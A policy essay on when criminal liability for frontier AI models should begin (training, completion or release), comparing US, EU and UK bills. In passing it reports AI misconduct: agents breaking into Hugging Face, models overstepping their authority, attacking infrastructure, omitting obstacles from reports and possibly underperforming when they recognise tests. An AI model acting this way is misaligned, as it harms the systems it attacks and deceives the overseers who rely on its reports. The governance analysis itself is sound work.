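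The strength of this incentive depends on the offence. If the prosecutor must prove that the managers consciously ran a substantial risk, the case may depend entirely on the memo. If the offence is training without required safeguards, the prosecutor can win without the memo, so the company gains little by destroying it or never writing it. This is a good reason to base the main offence on safeguards. But the incentive would return if judges used the memo to justify a longer sentence.

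Legislators could also require a written forecast before every large run and make failing to write one a breach. They should promise that a high estimate will never count against a developer who took the required precautions. An honest estimate of 20 per cent would oblige the company to train more carefully, and only a dishonest estimate would be a crime. Researchers would still be tempted to choose a convenient number, and it is hard to prove that someone did not believe their own forecast. Checking forecasts against later test results would at least expose companies whose estimates were consistently too low.

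Outside scrutiny makes it harder for a developer to keep a forecast off the record. OpenAI has agreed to give four independent organisations access to material such as checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would also have protected employees who reported that a large developer's activities posed a catastrophic risk. Under that version, a researcher whose manager had told them not to write down the 20 per cent forecast could have reported it to the Attorney General.

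## Should the offence begin when training ends?

If the offence began when training ends, the court would not have to forecast what the model could do, because the weights would exist and experts for both sides could test them. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had experts test it against a well-protected browser. The model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) used such results to justify classing the model as Critical for cybersecurity. A jury could understand this kind of evidence much more easily than a forecast based on a scaling law.

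A finished model also resembles the objects that the law already forbids people to possess, because a company can copy it, lend it, lock it away or have it stolen. As with drugs, guilt can begin later than possession, once somebody has read the test results. The offence would also cover models that a company never intends to release, such as the research model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face.

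But tests of a finished model can conflict. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's own biology tests showed little overall difference between GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra, while an outside tester, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. A jury might therefore hear two honest experts disagree about the same model.

### When is a model finished?

Frontier developers rarely stop training. OpenAI had been holding back large reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra. It restarted one on 28 August 2026, and four days later it announced that Astra itself was safe enough to release. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI wanted faster tests because developers increasingly update models without fully retraining them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* therefore allows for risk assessments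 during development and after release.

The end of pretraining is too early for the offence to begin, although it would give the statute a clear date, because reinforcement learning then adds many of the abilities that matter. The day the company approves a launch is too late, because it is nearly the same as release and never arrives for a model the company keeps to itself. If every checkpoint counted as a finished model, the offence would begin during the training run, and a developer would have to assess hundreds of files it will never use.

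A workable definition would apply to one copy of the weights at a time. Training would end for that copy on the earlier of two dates:

- when the run that produced it has stopped and has not resumed within, say, 14 days;
- when the developer first uses it for anything other than training or testing.

Many cities handle a similar problem in construction by requiring a certificate before people move into a building, even if the painters have not finished. OpenAI's process already includes a suitable moment, when a model moves from research to internal use. The company requires a safety review before that move, and its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block it.

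A developer could try to avoid the first date by doing a trivial amount of training every fortnight, so that the model was never finished. When deciding whether a model is finished, the statute should therefore ignore resumed training that uses less than a minimum share of the original run's computing power. But even a short burst of fine-tuning can make a safe model dangerous, for example by stopping it from refusing harmful requests, so the statute should still require the developer to repeat the most important tests after such training.

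If the developer trains the model further in earnest, it creates a new copy with its own finishing date. The old copy stays finished for as long as the developer keeps it.

### Would finishing GPT-6.1 Astra have been a crime?

OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what work it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, or relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It had improved in one respect, as it was less likely to slacken when a task became difficult.

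The Wall Street Journal reported, in a passage Zvi quotes, that OpenAI hoped to keep the base model (the model from which reinforcement learning starts) and train it further to make later versions of GPT-6.

GPT-6.1 Astra was probably finished under the definition above, because OpenAI had tested it as a candidate for release and chosen a launch month. Reusing the base model would not change this, as the new training would produce different copies.

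It is harder to say whether the model was dangerous enough for a criminal law. If the offence depended only on ability, GPT-6 Astra would have been illegal to hold as well, because it had already reached OpenAI's highest risk level. The law would also have treated GPT-6 Astra as worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker predecessor, even though GPT-6 Astra behaved better. In tests that OpenAI modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56 per cent of the time when its usual safeguards were off, while GPT-6 Astra never tried.

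If the law also considered behaviour, the case against GPT-6.1 Astra would be stronger, because it was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to exceed its instructions. But the published accounts do not include how often it did either, and nobody has reported that the model harmed anyone. The standard it failed to meet was also OpenAI's own, and a law that made each company's internal standard a criminal threshold would be hardest on the companies with the strictest standards.

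OpenAI should not have been guilty merely for finishing GPT-6.1 Astra. A fair offence would require the company to have known of the danger, and it learned of the faults by testing the model. The law should focus more on what OpenAI did once it had the results.

A sensible statute would have required OpenAI to encrypt the weights, limit access to staff studying the faults, preserve the test results and tell a regulator within a few days. OpenAI already encrypts checkpoints of Astra and similar models, according to its safety overview, so the encryption requirement would not have been hard to meet.

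There would have been little reason to make OpenAI delete the base model. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and stopping it from giving up too easily, which suggests that the faults came at least partly from reinforcement learning. It would be fair to let the company try again from the same base, provided it made a new safety case for the run. Even the faulty version may be worth keeping securely, because OpenAI tests its sandboxes by having its strongest models try to escape, and a model known to overstep its authority would be useful in those tests.

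Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to the company's safety report, which Zvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. That is a milder form of one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A legal duty to "fix" a dangerous model would need a measurable standard, because developers may reduce a fault without eliminating it.

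### The incentive not to test

Suppose a statute makes it a crime to knowingly hold a finished model that can attack a power grid without human help. Two companies finish equally dangerous models, but only one tests its model and discovers the ability. That company is now at risk of prosecution even though it behaved better than the other, which is innocent because it didn't know what its model could do.

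American courts have a doctrine called wilful blindness, which the Supreme Court described in a 2011 patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB*. People count as knowing a fact if they believed there was a high probability that it was true and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine would help prosecutors against a company whose last three models could all attack power grids, but not against the managers in the earlier example who read a memo giving a 20 per cent chance of danger, because that is not a high probability.

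Legislators could instead extend the offence to any developer that had reason to know its model was dangerous. The jury would then decide whether a reasonable company would have run the tests. A company that skipped them would still have an advantage, though a smaller one, because it could dispute whether it had reason to know, while a company that found the danger through testing would have given the prosecutor certain proof. Strict liability would make both companies guilty, but it would also convict a company whose thorough tests had missed the danger.

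The lack of toxicity data under US chemicals law suggests that companies often skip tests they do not have to run. Fear of the results was probably not their only reason for skipping them, since testing also costs money.

Commercial pressure works in the other direction for some faults. Customers dislike an assistant that misreports its work. Zvi recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a decision in the normal course of business. OpenAI would have had a reason to look for those faults under almost any law. But few customers would complain about a model's ability to design a pathogen, so a frightened company would be most tempted to drop tests for the most dangerous abilities.

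### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is a duty to test. The second company would then be guilty of failing to test its model, whatever the model could do. European chemicals law did this by requiring a standard set of tests before a chemical could be marketed. For AI, a regulator would have to choose the tests and update them, and the developer would have to complete them within a fixed time after training ended and before any internal use. The law would also need containment rules for testing and an exemption for holding a dangerous model while testing it, like the one in SB 1047 for reasonable evaluation.

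This duty would be less effective if models learn to recognise tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra, according to the safety report that Zvi quotes. Zvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra may have underperformed in some biology tests for this reason, though this is his interpretation of mixed results. A developer that ran the required tests honestly should still not be convicted if the tests missed something. The regulator could reduce the risk of this by having outsiders run some of the tests with methods the developer had not seen.

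A grace period deals with what happens after a bad result. The Model Penal Code already contains a modest version, because it counts possession as an act only if people knowingly obtained the thing or knew they had it for long enough to get rid of it. This protects a driver who has just found a stranger's heroin in the car. It would help an AI developer less, because the developer plainly obtained its own weights on purpose, so a statute should set out the period expressly.

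US rules on dangerous microbes offer a closer model. Knowingly possessing one of the listed microbes without registration can lead to five years in prison. But a hospital laboratory cannot know whether a patient's sample contains anthrax until it has done the test. The rules exempt the laboratory if it keeps the sample secure, reports the finding and, generally within seven days, destroys the microbe or transfers it to a registered laboratory.

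An AI developer is in much the same position when a test reveals a dangerous ability. The law could require it to secure the weights at once and then, within perhaps 30 days, delete them, correct the fault or obtain permission to keep them for research. Correction should be an option because a model, unlike anthrax, can sometimes be made safer by further training. Deleting a model is also less certain than destroying a microbe in a dish, because the developer has to find every copy.

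Legislators would have to decide when the period starts. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, but did not confirm this until 1 September. If the period had started with the first suspicion, seven days would have run out long before the company finished its tests. Starting it only at confirmation could have let a less scrupulous company delay it by testing for months without reaching a conclusion. The duty to secure the weights should begin with a serious suspicion, while the 30 days should begin with a confirmed result or a fixed date after the suspicion, whichever comes first.

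The statute should list the precautions that make a system "secure" and protect a developer that takes them, because even a carefully defended system can have vulnerabilities. Singh reported in October, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, that METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, although the company had spent months strengthening it.

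The third remedy is to protect people who report promptly. American law on oil spills requires the person in charge of a ship or facility to notify the government immediately. Failing to do so is punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors may not use the notice against that person in a criminal case, except to prove that the person lied, but the company has no such protection.

An AI statute could copy this rule for engineers and managers, who might otherwise hesitate to report a model they had helped to make. The company needs some protection too, because it decides whether to test at all. Prosecutors should not be able to use its report to prove that it had knowingly held a dangerous model before then. They should still be able to use other evidence, and to prosecute the company if it reports the model and then leaves it on an unprotected server, because otherwise a company could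 report every model it made and carry on as before.

The three remedies work best together, because a grace period and protection for reports do nothing about a company that never tests. The duty to test also needs a serious penalty. Suppose a finished model is worth $5 billion and has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If failure means deletion, honest testing costs the company $1 billion on average, far more than paying a $10 million fine for not testing. The risk of prison for managers who knowingly skip the tests is harder to treat as a business expense.

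A less severe outcome for models that fail would reduce the temptation further. If the company could keep the base model and correct the fault for $200 million, honest testing would cost it only $40 million on average. These figures are invented, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with a new version seven weeks after shelving it, so a failed test need not cost a developer close to the full value of its model.

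## What is gained and lost by waiting for release?

If the offence begins at release, a developer that shelves a model after a failed test, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, needs no grace period because it has not committed the offence. Most AI safety laws and bills already use release as their main trigger, usually calling it "deployment". Their definitions of that term show what a criminal statute would have to settle.

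### What counts as release?

New York has tried two answers. The first, in the original print of Assembly Bill A6453, the 2025 bill behind the RAISE Act, defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it foreseeably available to others, except as reasonably necessary for training, testing or obeying the law. A company would therefore have deployed a model as soon as its own engineers began writing software with it, and the bill would have prohibited that use if it created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of $1 billion in damage.

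The replacement text, A9449, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A9449 has no ban on unreasonably risky deployment. Large developers must still manage the risks of internal use and send the state a summary of their assessments, normally every three months, but A9449 doesn't forbid a company from using a dangerous model for its own research.

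California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines deployment the same way. Developers must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it, and the civil penalty is at most $1 million per violation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, while SB 1047 also covered auditors and companies that rent out computing power.

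U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, data or weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* gives the threshold as 10^26 operations. A breach would cost at least $1 million a day.

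But S. 2938 sets no pass mark. The programme would give each developer a report on its model, and the developer could release the model even if the results were very poor. The government could easily prove that a company had not taken part, but the bill would give it no power to act against a company that took part and ignored the results.

The bill's definition of "deploy" covers providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". This clearly includes publishing a model's weights. Whether it includes offering a chatbot is less clear, because users send messages to the developer's servers and the model itself never leaves them. A civil court would probably include chatbots, since the senators are very unlikely to have meant to exempt the industry's main product, but a criminal court might give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

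The bill also leaves unclear whether a criminal or civil court would hear the case. It provides that an offender "shall be fined", which is how Congress usually words a crime, while civil statutes generally use "civil penalty". But it has no prison term and no mental element. The duty to take part also covers developers who have taken steps to start a training run, so the fines could in principle begin long before release.

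The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies New York's newer definition almost word for word. Most of its penalties are civil. A developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their risks, including those from internal use. The only offence that carries a prison sentence is willfully breaching an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce, for which the maximum is ten years.

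Anthropic's draft, the AEGIS Act, gives the government less power, because only a judge could suspend a model. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

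### Early notice in Europe

The EU AI Act attaches most of its duties for general-purpose models to placing them on the market, which means making them available in the EU for the first time. Research and testing before then are mostly outside the Act. But the duty to notify the European Commission can begin much earlier. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold or of learning that it will.

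Suppose a developer plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations over 90 days at a steady pace. The run will pass the European threshold on the third day. The developer knows this once the plan is settled, so the notice may be due before the run begins. According to the Act's preamble, companies allocate computing power in advance and can therefore tell how much a run will use.

Failing to give notice would be easy to prove, since a prosecutor would need only the plan and the date the Commission heard about it. But the duty falls on a "provider", meaning someone who places a model on the market, so a company that trained a model purely for its own use would probably owe no notice.

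New York's original print had a stricter early duty for newcomers. Anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would make them a large developer if completed as planned needed a written safety protocol before training. The protocol did not have to include a testing procedure, presumably because there was nothing yet to test. This wording solves the problem of regulating a company that has never trained a frontier model, but unfortunately A9449 does not include it.

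### Which of these rules are law?

| Measure | Internal use | Sanctions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, original print | Counts as deployment | Civil: 5% of the cost of training computation, then 15% | Superseded |
| RAISE Act, A9449 | Risk summaries | Civil: $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 53 | Risk summaries | Civil: $1 million per violation | In force |
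| S. 2938 | No separate rule | At least $1 million a day, not labelled civil or criminal | Referred to a Senate committee in 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Risk summaries, outside assessment, emergency orders | Civil, except for willful breach of an emergency order | In a House committee |
| AEGIS draft | A judge could suspend use | No criminal penalty reported | Circulating among lawmakers |
| EU AI Act | Mostly outside | Administrative: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force |

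The federal bills will lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends in early January. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trahan has since proposed changing the bill so that stronger state laws would survive it, but the new text was still unpublished on 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

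Democrats won both chambers in November, but it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They could reintroduce any of these bills or write new ones.

### The case for waiting

Release is a deliberate act with a date. A manager approves the launch, engineers open access or upload the files, and the company's logs record the time to the minute. The law therefore doesn't need a 14-day rule to decide whether release has happened, as it would if the crime began when training ended.

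The developer has usually finished its main tests by the time it releases a model, and the law can require this. If a company may not sell a model until it has tested it and published the results, it has a strong commercial reason to test. It can also shelve an alarming model without penalty. This removes much of the incentive to avoid testing, but only for models the company wants to sell.

A crime that begins at release also doesn't cover models that developers abandon before then. Developers train many models that turn out to be useless, too expensive or badly behaved, and the public gains nothing from a prosecution over a model that was never released and hurt nobody.

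Fair notice is also easier, because the developer chooses the release date. It can consult its lawyers or the regulator beforehand, and it has had months to change its mind. Ashworth and Zedner's worry about punishing people for choices they have not yet made does not arise.

Release is also when most of the danger from misuse begins, and when some of the best evidence appears. In June 2026 Anthropic gave the US government a preview of its latest model, Fable 5, and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported that days after Anthropic released the model to the public, the government discovered that people could bypass the model's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). Either the preview did not reveal this weakness, or it did and nobody was persuaded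 that the weakness mattered.

The government responded by ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic called this disproportionate and warned that the same approach could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the warning is sound for anyone drafting a release offence. Determined users have found ways round the safeguards of most models, so if releasing a model with bypassable safeguards were a crime, hardly any company could release one. A fair release offence would instead depend on whether the developer skipped the required tests, or knew of a grave danger and released the model anyway.

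### Nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic obeyed an order to stop access to its two most advanced models on 12 June and restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. It could obey because customers used the models through services that the company could switch off.

If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have switched the model off. People copy popular models to other sites within hours. Anyone with a copy can then run it outside the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals, just as a thief with stolen weights could. A developer that later discovers a dangerous ability can warn the police, but it cannot recall the copies.

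The threat of prison might still deter a reckless developer from publishing. But it works badly on overconfident developers, who don't expect their model to be dangerous or themselves to be prosecuted for it. With most products, the law can make up for this by ordering a recall. A car maker that overlooked a faulty brake can repair most of the cars before they crash.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an emergency order would cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, unless the Secretary decided otherwise. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted together with them. A student with no connection to the developer who had downloaded the weights a week earlier could keep using them. Congress could extend such orders to people like the student, but the police would then have to find thousands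 of copies on private computers, many of them abroad.

Models that stay on the developer's servers are easier to withdraw, but the withdrawal may be incomplete. A competitor can use a model's answers to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called distillation, and switching off the original would not affect the copy. New York's original print treated a model distilled from a large frontier model as a frontier model too, even if it needed much less computing power.

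Once a developer publishes a harmless model, users can rely on it permanently because the developer cannot raise the price or withdraw it. Independent researchers can also examine it in ways that a paid connection does not allow. These are good reasons against restricting published models in general.

Publishing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a safe one. If a developer waits three months and finds nothing wrong, the public loses three months of use, but if it publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons, the harm may be permanent. For models near that level of danger, the law has to apply before publication.

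### Models that never leave the company

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists four risks that its proposals address. It says the biological risk arises if companies release systems without safeguards. It also lists AI systems that automate AI research, which could make the other dangers worse. But a company can automate its research for years without releasing the model that does it. Loss of control can also happen inside the company, as the break-ins during testing showed.

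Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system, with civil-style penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both limits would have excluded the incident that prompted the bill, since an unreleased model did most of the hacking and the hacking began in a test.

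Reporting rules can have a similar gap. In New York, losing control of a model will count as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in that harmed only computers would probably not qualify on that ground. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control.

A release trigger may also encourage companies to keep their strongest models to themselves. Suppose a developer has a model that is excellent at writing software but would fail the tests required for release. The developer could sell programs written by the model instead. Because customers would never use the model directly, the developer would face none of the duties that come with release. The EU AI Act partly addresses this. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's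 rights.

New York's original definition deals with the problem more simply by counting the developer's own use as deployment. This would preserve most of the advantages of waiting. By the time a company gives its staff access to a model, it can have finished the tests, and its records will show when that access began. Abandoned models would still create no liability as long as nobody had used them.

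Separating use from testing would be harder. An engineer who asks a new model to repair a real fault in the company's software is partly using it and partly testing it. A9449 refers to using a model "extensively internally", which is adequate for a safety plan but too vague for a criminal charge. A statute could instead name something a court can check, such as connecting the model to systems the business relies on, or giving accounts to more than 100 employees. Any number will be somewhat arbitrary, but employees and managers would at least know the threshold.

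### Does releasing a model in stages help?

Companies often release a model gradually. They may start with outside testers, then admit a few chosen customers, then open a paid service, and perhaps publish the weights later. Each step exposes more people to the model, and the company can reverse any step before it publishes the weights.

A small release can reveal faults that laboratory tests miss. If 1,000 customers each send 20 requests a day for 30 days, the model described earlier, which gives dangerous help once in every 100,000 requests, will receive 600,000 requests and should give about six dangerous answers. The chance of it giving none is about a quarter of one per cent. But finding the fault this way depends on the customers asking the same kinds of question as the general public and on somebody noticing the dangerous answers. Carefully chosen customers are unlikely to behave like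 terrorists, so the release may reveal little about deliberate misuse.

Releasing a model in stages also makes deployment harder to define. Under S. 2938, lending a copy of the weights to an independent tester would appear to be deployment, because the bill has no exception for evaluation. Under A9449 and the FRONTIER Act, it would not be deployment if evaluation was the primary purpose. A developer could try to use that exception by calling its first 50 paying customers "evaluation partners", and a court would have to look at what they did with the model and whether anyone read their reports. A clearer rule would exempt only testers who do not pay for access and do not use the results in their business.

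The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights as a separate step. It lists publication as an example of a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk report even if customers have been using the model for a year. This is a useful precedent for a criminal statute, which could require stronger tests and set a heavier sentence at this stage because publication is irreversible. However, adding requirements at publication does nothing about a model that stays inside the company.

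### A power to block release

In June, the US government blocked access to Anthropic's models using export controls, which carry criminal penalties but were not designed for this purpose. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, objected that customers had no notice and that there was no formal process.

The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a procedure. If the Secretary of Commerce preliminarily determined that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, without notice if there was no time to give it. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. The order could stop development and internal use as well as release,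 which would address the complaint about models that never leave the company.

It also makes a criminal case much simpler. To convict someone of willfully breaching an order, the prosecutor would have to show that the order applied to them and that they knew about it and disobeyed it. The jury would not have to decide how dangerous the model was. Defendants could not claim they lacked fair notice, since the order must describe what it forbids and how the developer can get it lifted. But a developer who recklessly releases a model before any order exists commits no crime under this provision.

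A court might decide that a harm isn't "imminent" if someone who downloads a model's weights could take a year to make a weapon with its help. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk. Under that wording, the risk has to exist now, but the deaths may come later. Anthropic's draft, as the press describes it, requires a foreseeable and imminent danger, which a judge might read more narrowly.

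Requiring an independent judge's approval could stop a minister from blocking a rival's model to please a political ally, or from holding up every launch after one bad headline. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order had replaced it, unless the developer argued that the law was unconstitutional. But a judge who has to hear technical evidence may be too slow to stop a company from publishing weights that night. A reasonable compromise would be an order that lapses after a few days unless a judge confirms it.

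Neither power is much use if the government learns of the danger too late. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers must publish their risk report "before, or concurrently with" release, so a company could post the report and the weights at the same time. Outside assessors would have to tell the Secretary about an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need an assessor, so a smaller company could publish a frontier model's weights without any warning.

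A waiting period would close this gap. The law could require a developer to send the government its test results 30 days before publishing a frontier model's weights, and make it a crime to publish the weights sooner. The prosecutor would have to prove when the developer sent the results, when it published the weights, and that it knew the basic facts that made the rule apply, such as the size of the training run. A few days would probably be enough for a model on the developer's own servers, since the developer could still be ordered to switch it off.

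## Could one statute use several triggers?

One statute could set a light penalty for starting a training run carelessly and a heavy one for releasing a dangerous model. SB 1047 divided its duties between training and use, but breaching them was not a crime. Other proposals give developers different duties at different stages, and some add prison sentences.

### Which breaches would be crimes?

U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. During training, developers of models above 10^26 operations would have had to follow government standards for reducing weapons and hacking risks and for protecting the weights. Before release, they would have had to run a test designed by a new office in the Department of Commerce and send the office the results. The office would then have had up to 90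 days to review the model and could have prohibited its release.

The only crime in the Romney bill was knowingly releasing a model after the office had prohibited it, which carried up to ten years in prison. Every other breach, including training without the required security, carried a civil fine of up to $1 million a day.

As with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, this would have made a criminal case simple. But the bill did not expressly forbid a company from releasing a model during the review. A company that expected to fail the review could have released it on day 30 and risked only a fine. The Department could have added a waiting period by regulation, but breaching it would still not have been a crime.

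The bill also shared SB 1047's drafting problem. It defined a covered model as one that "is accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could have argued that the training duties did not apply until release, when they would be useless. The sponsors clearly meant otherwise, since they defined a developer to include anyone taking steps to start a training run. The bill lapsed about two weeks after its introduction, when that Congress ended.

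The Center for AI Policy, a research organisation in Washington, published a much stricter model bill in April 2024. Zvi's *RTFB* goes through it section by section. Developers of "high-concern" systems, which included anything at or near the frontier, would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, possessing the weights and deployment. Developers of less worrying systems would have had to register their training plans, test the model every month and stop if it scored 80 per cent on any specified benchmark.

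This bill did criminalise some breaches during training. Training after officials had refused a permit was a felony, as were knowingly breaking a permit's conditions and lying in an application, and each carried 10 to 25 years in prison. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was only a misdemeanour, with six months to a year in prison. Zvi disliked the incentive this created, because a company that expected a refusal would have faced a far lighter penalty if it trained without applying than if it trained after being refused.

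ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, has made two proposals for the UK. One, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, recommends separate licences for training above 10^25 operations, for large data centres, and for building applications on a licensed model. It names no crimes or penalties.

Its second proposal, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, contains many of them. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has introduced the bill in Parliament, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It is a private member's bill, and such bills usually have little chance of becoming law without government support (MLex, 2026).

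In ControlAI's draft, the least serious offence for developers is failing to take precautions that ministers prescribe, such as filtering training data so that a model does not become better at hacking, and it is punished with a fine. Developing superintelligence intentionally or recklessly carries up to life in prison, as does deploying or operating it, which would include internal use.

A developer could move quickly from the lowest offence to the highest. A court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence if the developer's work had materially improved a model's hacking ability. It would also treat a missed precaution related to that risk as proof of recklessness, unless there was evidence to the contrary. A company that skipped the data filter and produced a better hacking model could therefore face the most serious charge in the bill, even though nobody had built a superintelligence.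 Most new frontier models are better at hacking than their predecessors, so for many developers the case would depend on the missed precaution.

The draft also mistakenly attaches the fine to section 13(7), which requires ministers to review their own risk assessment, instead of section 13(9), which creates the offence. MPs could easily correct this.

### A graded design

A better graded statute would have three offences, each of which a prosecutor could prove from evidence that exists when the offence begins:

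- **Start:** knowingly starting or continuing a run planned to exceed 10^26 operations without a tested sandbox, live monitoring and specified protection for the weights. The company would pay a fine for each day, and responsible managers could receive up to a year in prison.
- **Completion:** knowingly using or releasing a finished model before it has had the required tests, or knowingly using or failing to secure a model that has failed them. The maximum would be five years.
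- **Release:** releasing a model while knowing that it has failed the tests for the most dangerous abilities. The maximum would be 15 years.

These sentences are only illustrative, but they match maximums in the US laws on new chemicals and dangerous microbes.

The second offence should sometimes apply before training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are also hardest to identify. If a checkpoint fails a developer's test, the duty to secure it should begin immediately, but the developer should still have a grace period to correct or delete it. The developer would have to act on bad results it already has, but would not have to test every checkpoint.

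A company that knowingly trains without the required safeguards should also face the same penalty whether or not it asked an official for permission. Otherwise the statute would repeat the mistake Zvi found in the Center for AI Policy's bill.

### One developer under four statutes

Suppose a developer starts a 120-day training run of 3 × 10^26 operations on 1 January. Nobody has tested the sandbox, and nobody is monitoring the model. On 1 March, halfway through, a checkpoint breaks into a realistic copy of a power company's control system. The managers read the result and let the run continue without adding safeguards.

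Training ends on 30 April. On 10 May employees start using the model to write software, with internet access and no special security. The company releases it to the public on 10 November.

The graded statute can be compared with three simpler ones. The start-only statute contains only the first offence. The completion-only statute makes it a crime to knowingly use, or fail to secure, a finished model that can attack a power grid. The release-only statute makes it a crime to knowingly release such a model. Under the definition suggested earlier, the model in this example is finished on 10 May, when employees first use it.

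| Statute | First date of liability | Facts to prove | Harm that could still be prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start only | 1 January | The planned size of the run, the missing safeguards, and the managers' knowledge of both | All harm from the new model |
| Completion only | 10 May | A finished model, its dangerous ability, the managers' knowledge of it, and unprotected use | Harm from internal use, later theft and release, but not harm during training |
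| Release only | 10 November | The dangerous ability, the managers' knowledge of it, and the launch | Harm after release, if the company can still withdraw the model |
| Graded | 1 January for the first offence, 1 March for the second and 10 November for the third | For the first, the same as under start only; for the second, the failed test and the lack of security; for the third, the failed test, knowledge of it and the launch | All harm from the new model |

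The start date depends on the law's exact wording. If the law covered only runs that had already used more than 10^26 operations, a developer working at a steady pace would not be liable until about 9 February.

The start-only and graded statutes could prevent the same harm, but they give the managers different reasons to stop. Under the start-only statute, the managers have committed the whole offence on 1 January, so no single maximum sentence suits both the decision to stop and the decision to release. A one-year maximum would not increase if they ignored the checkpoint or released the model. Legislators could raise it to 15 years to deter the release, but managers who stopped in alarm on 1 March would then face a 15-year maximum too.

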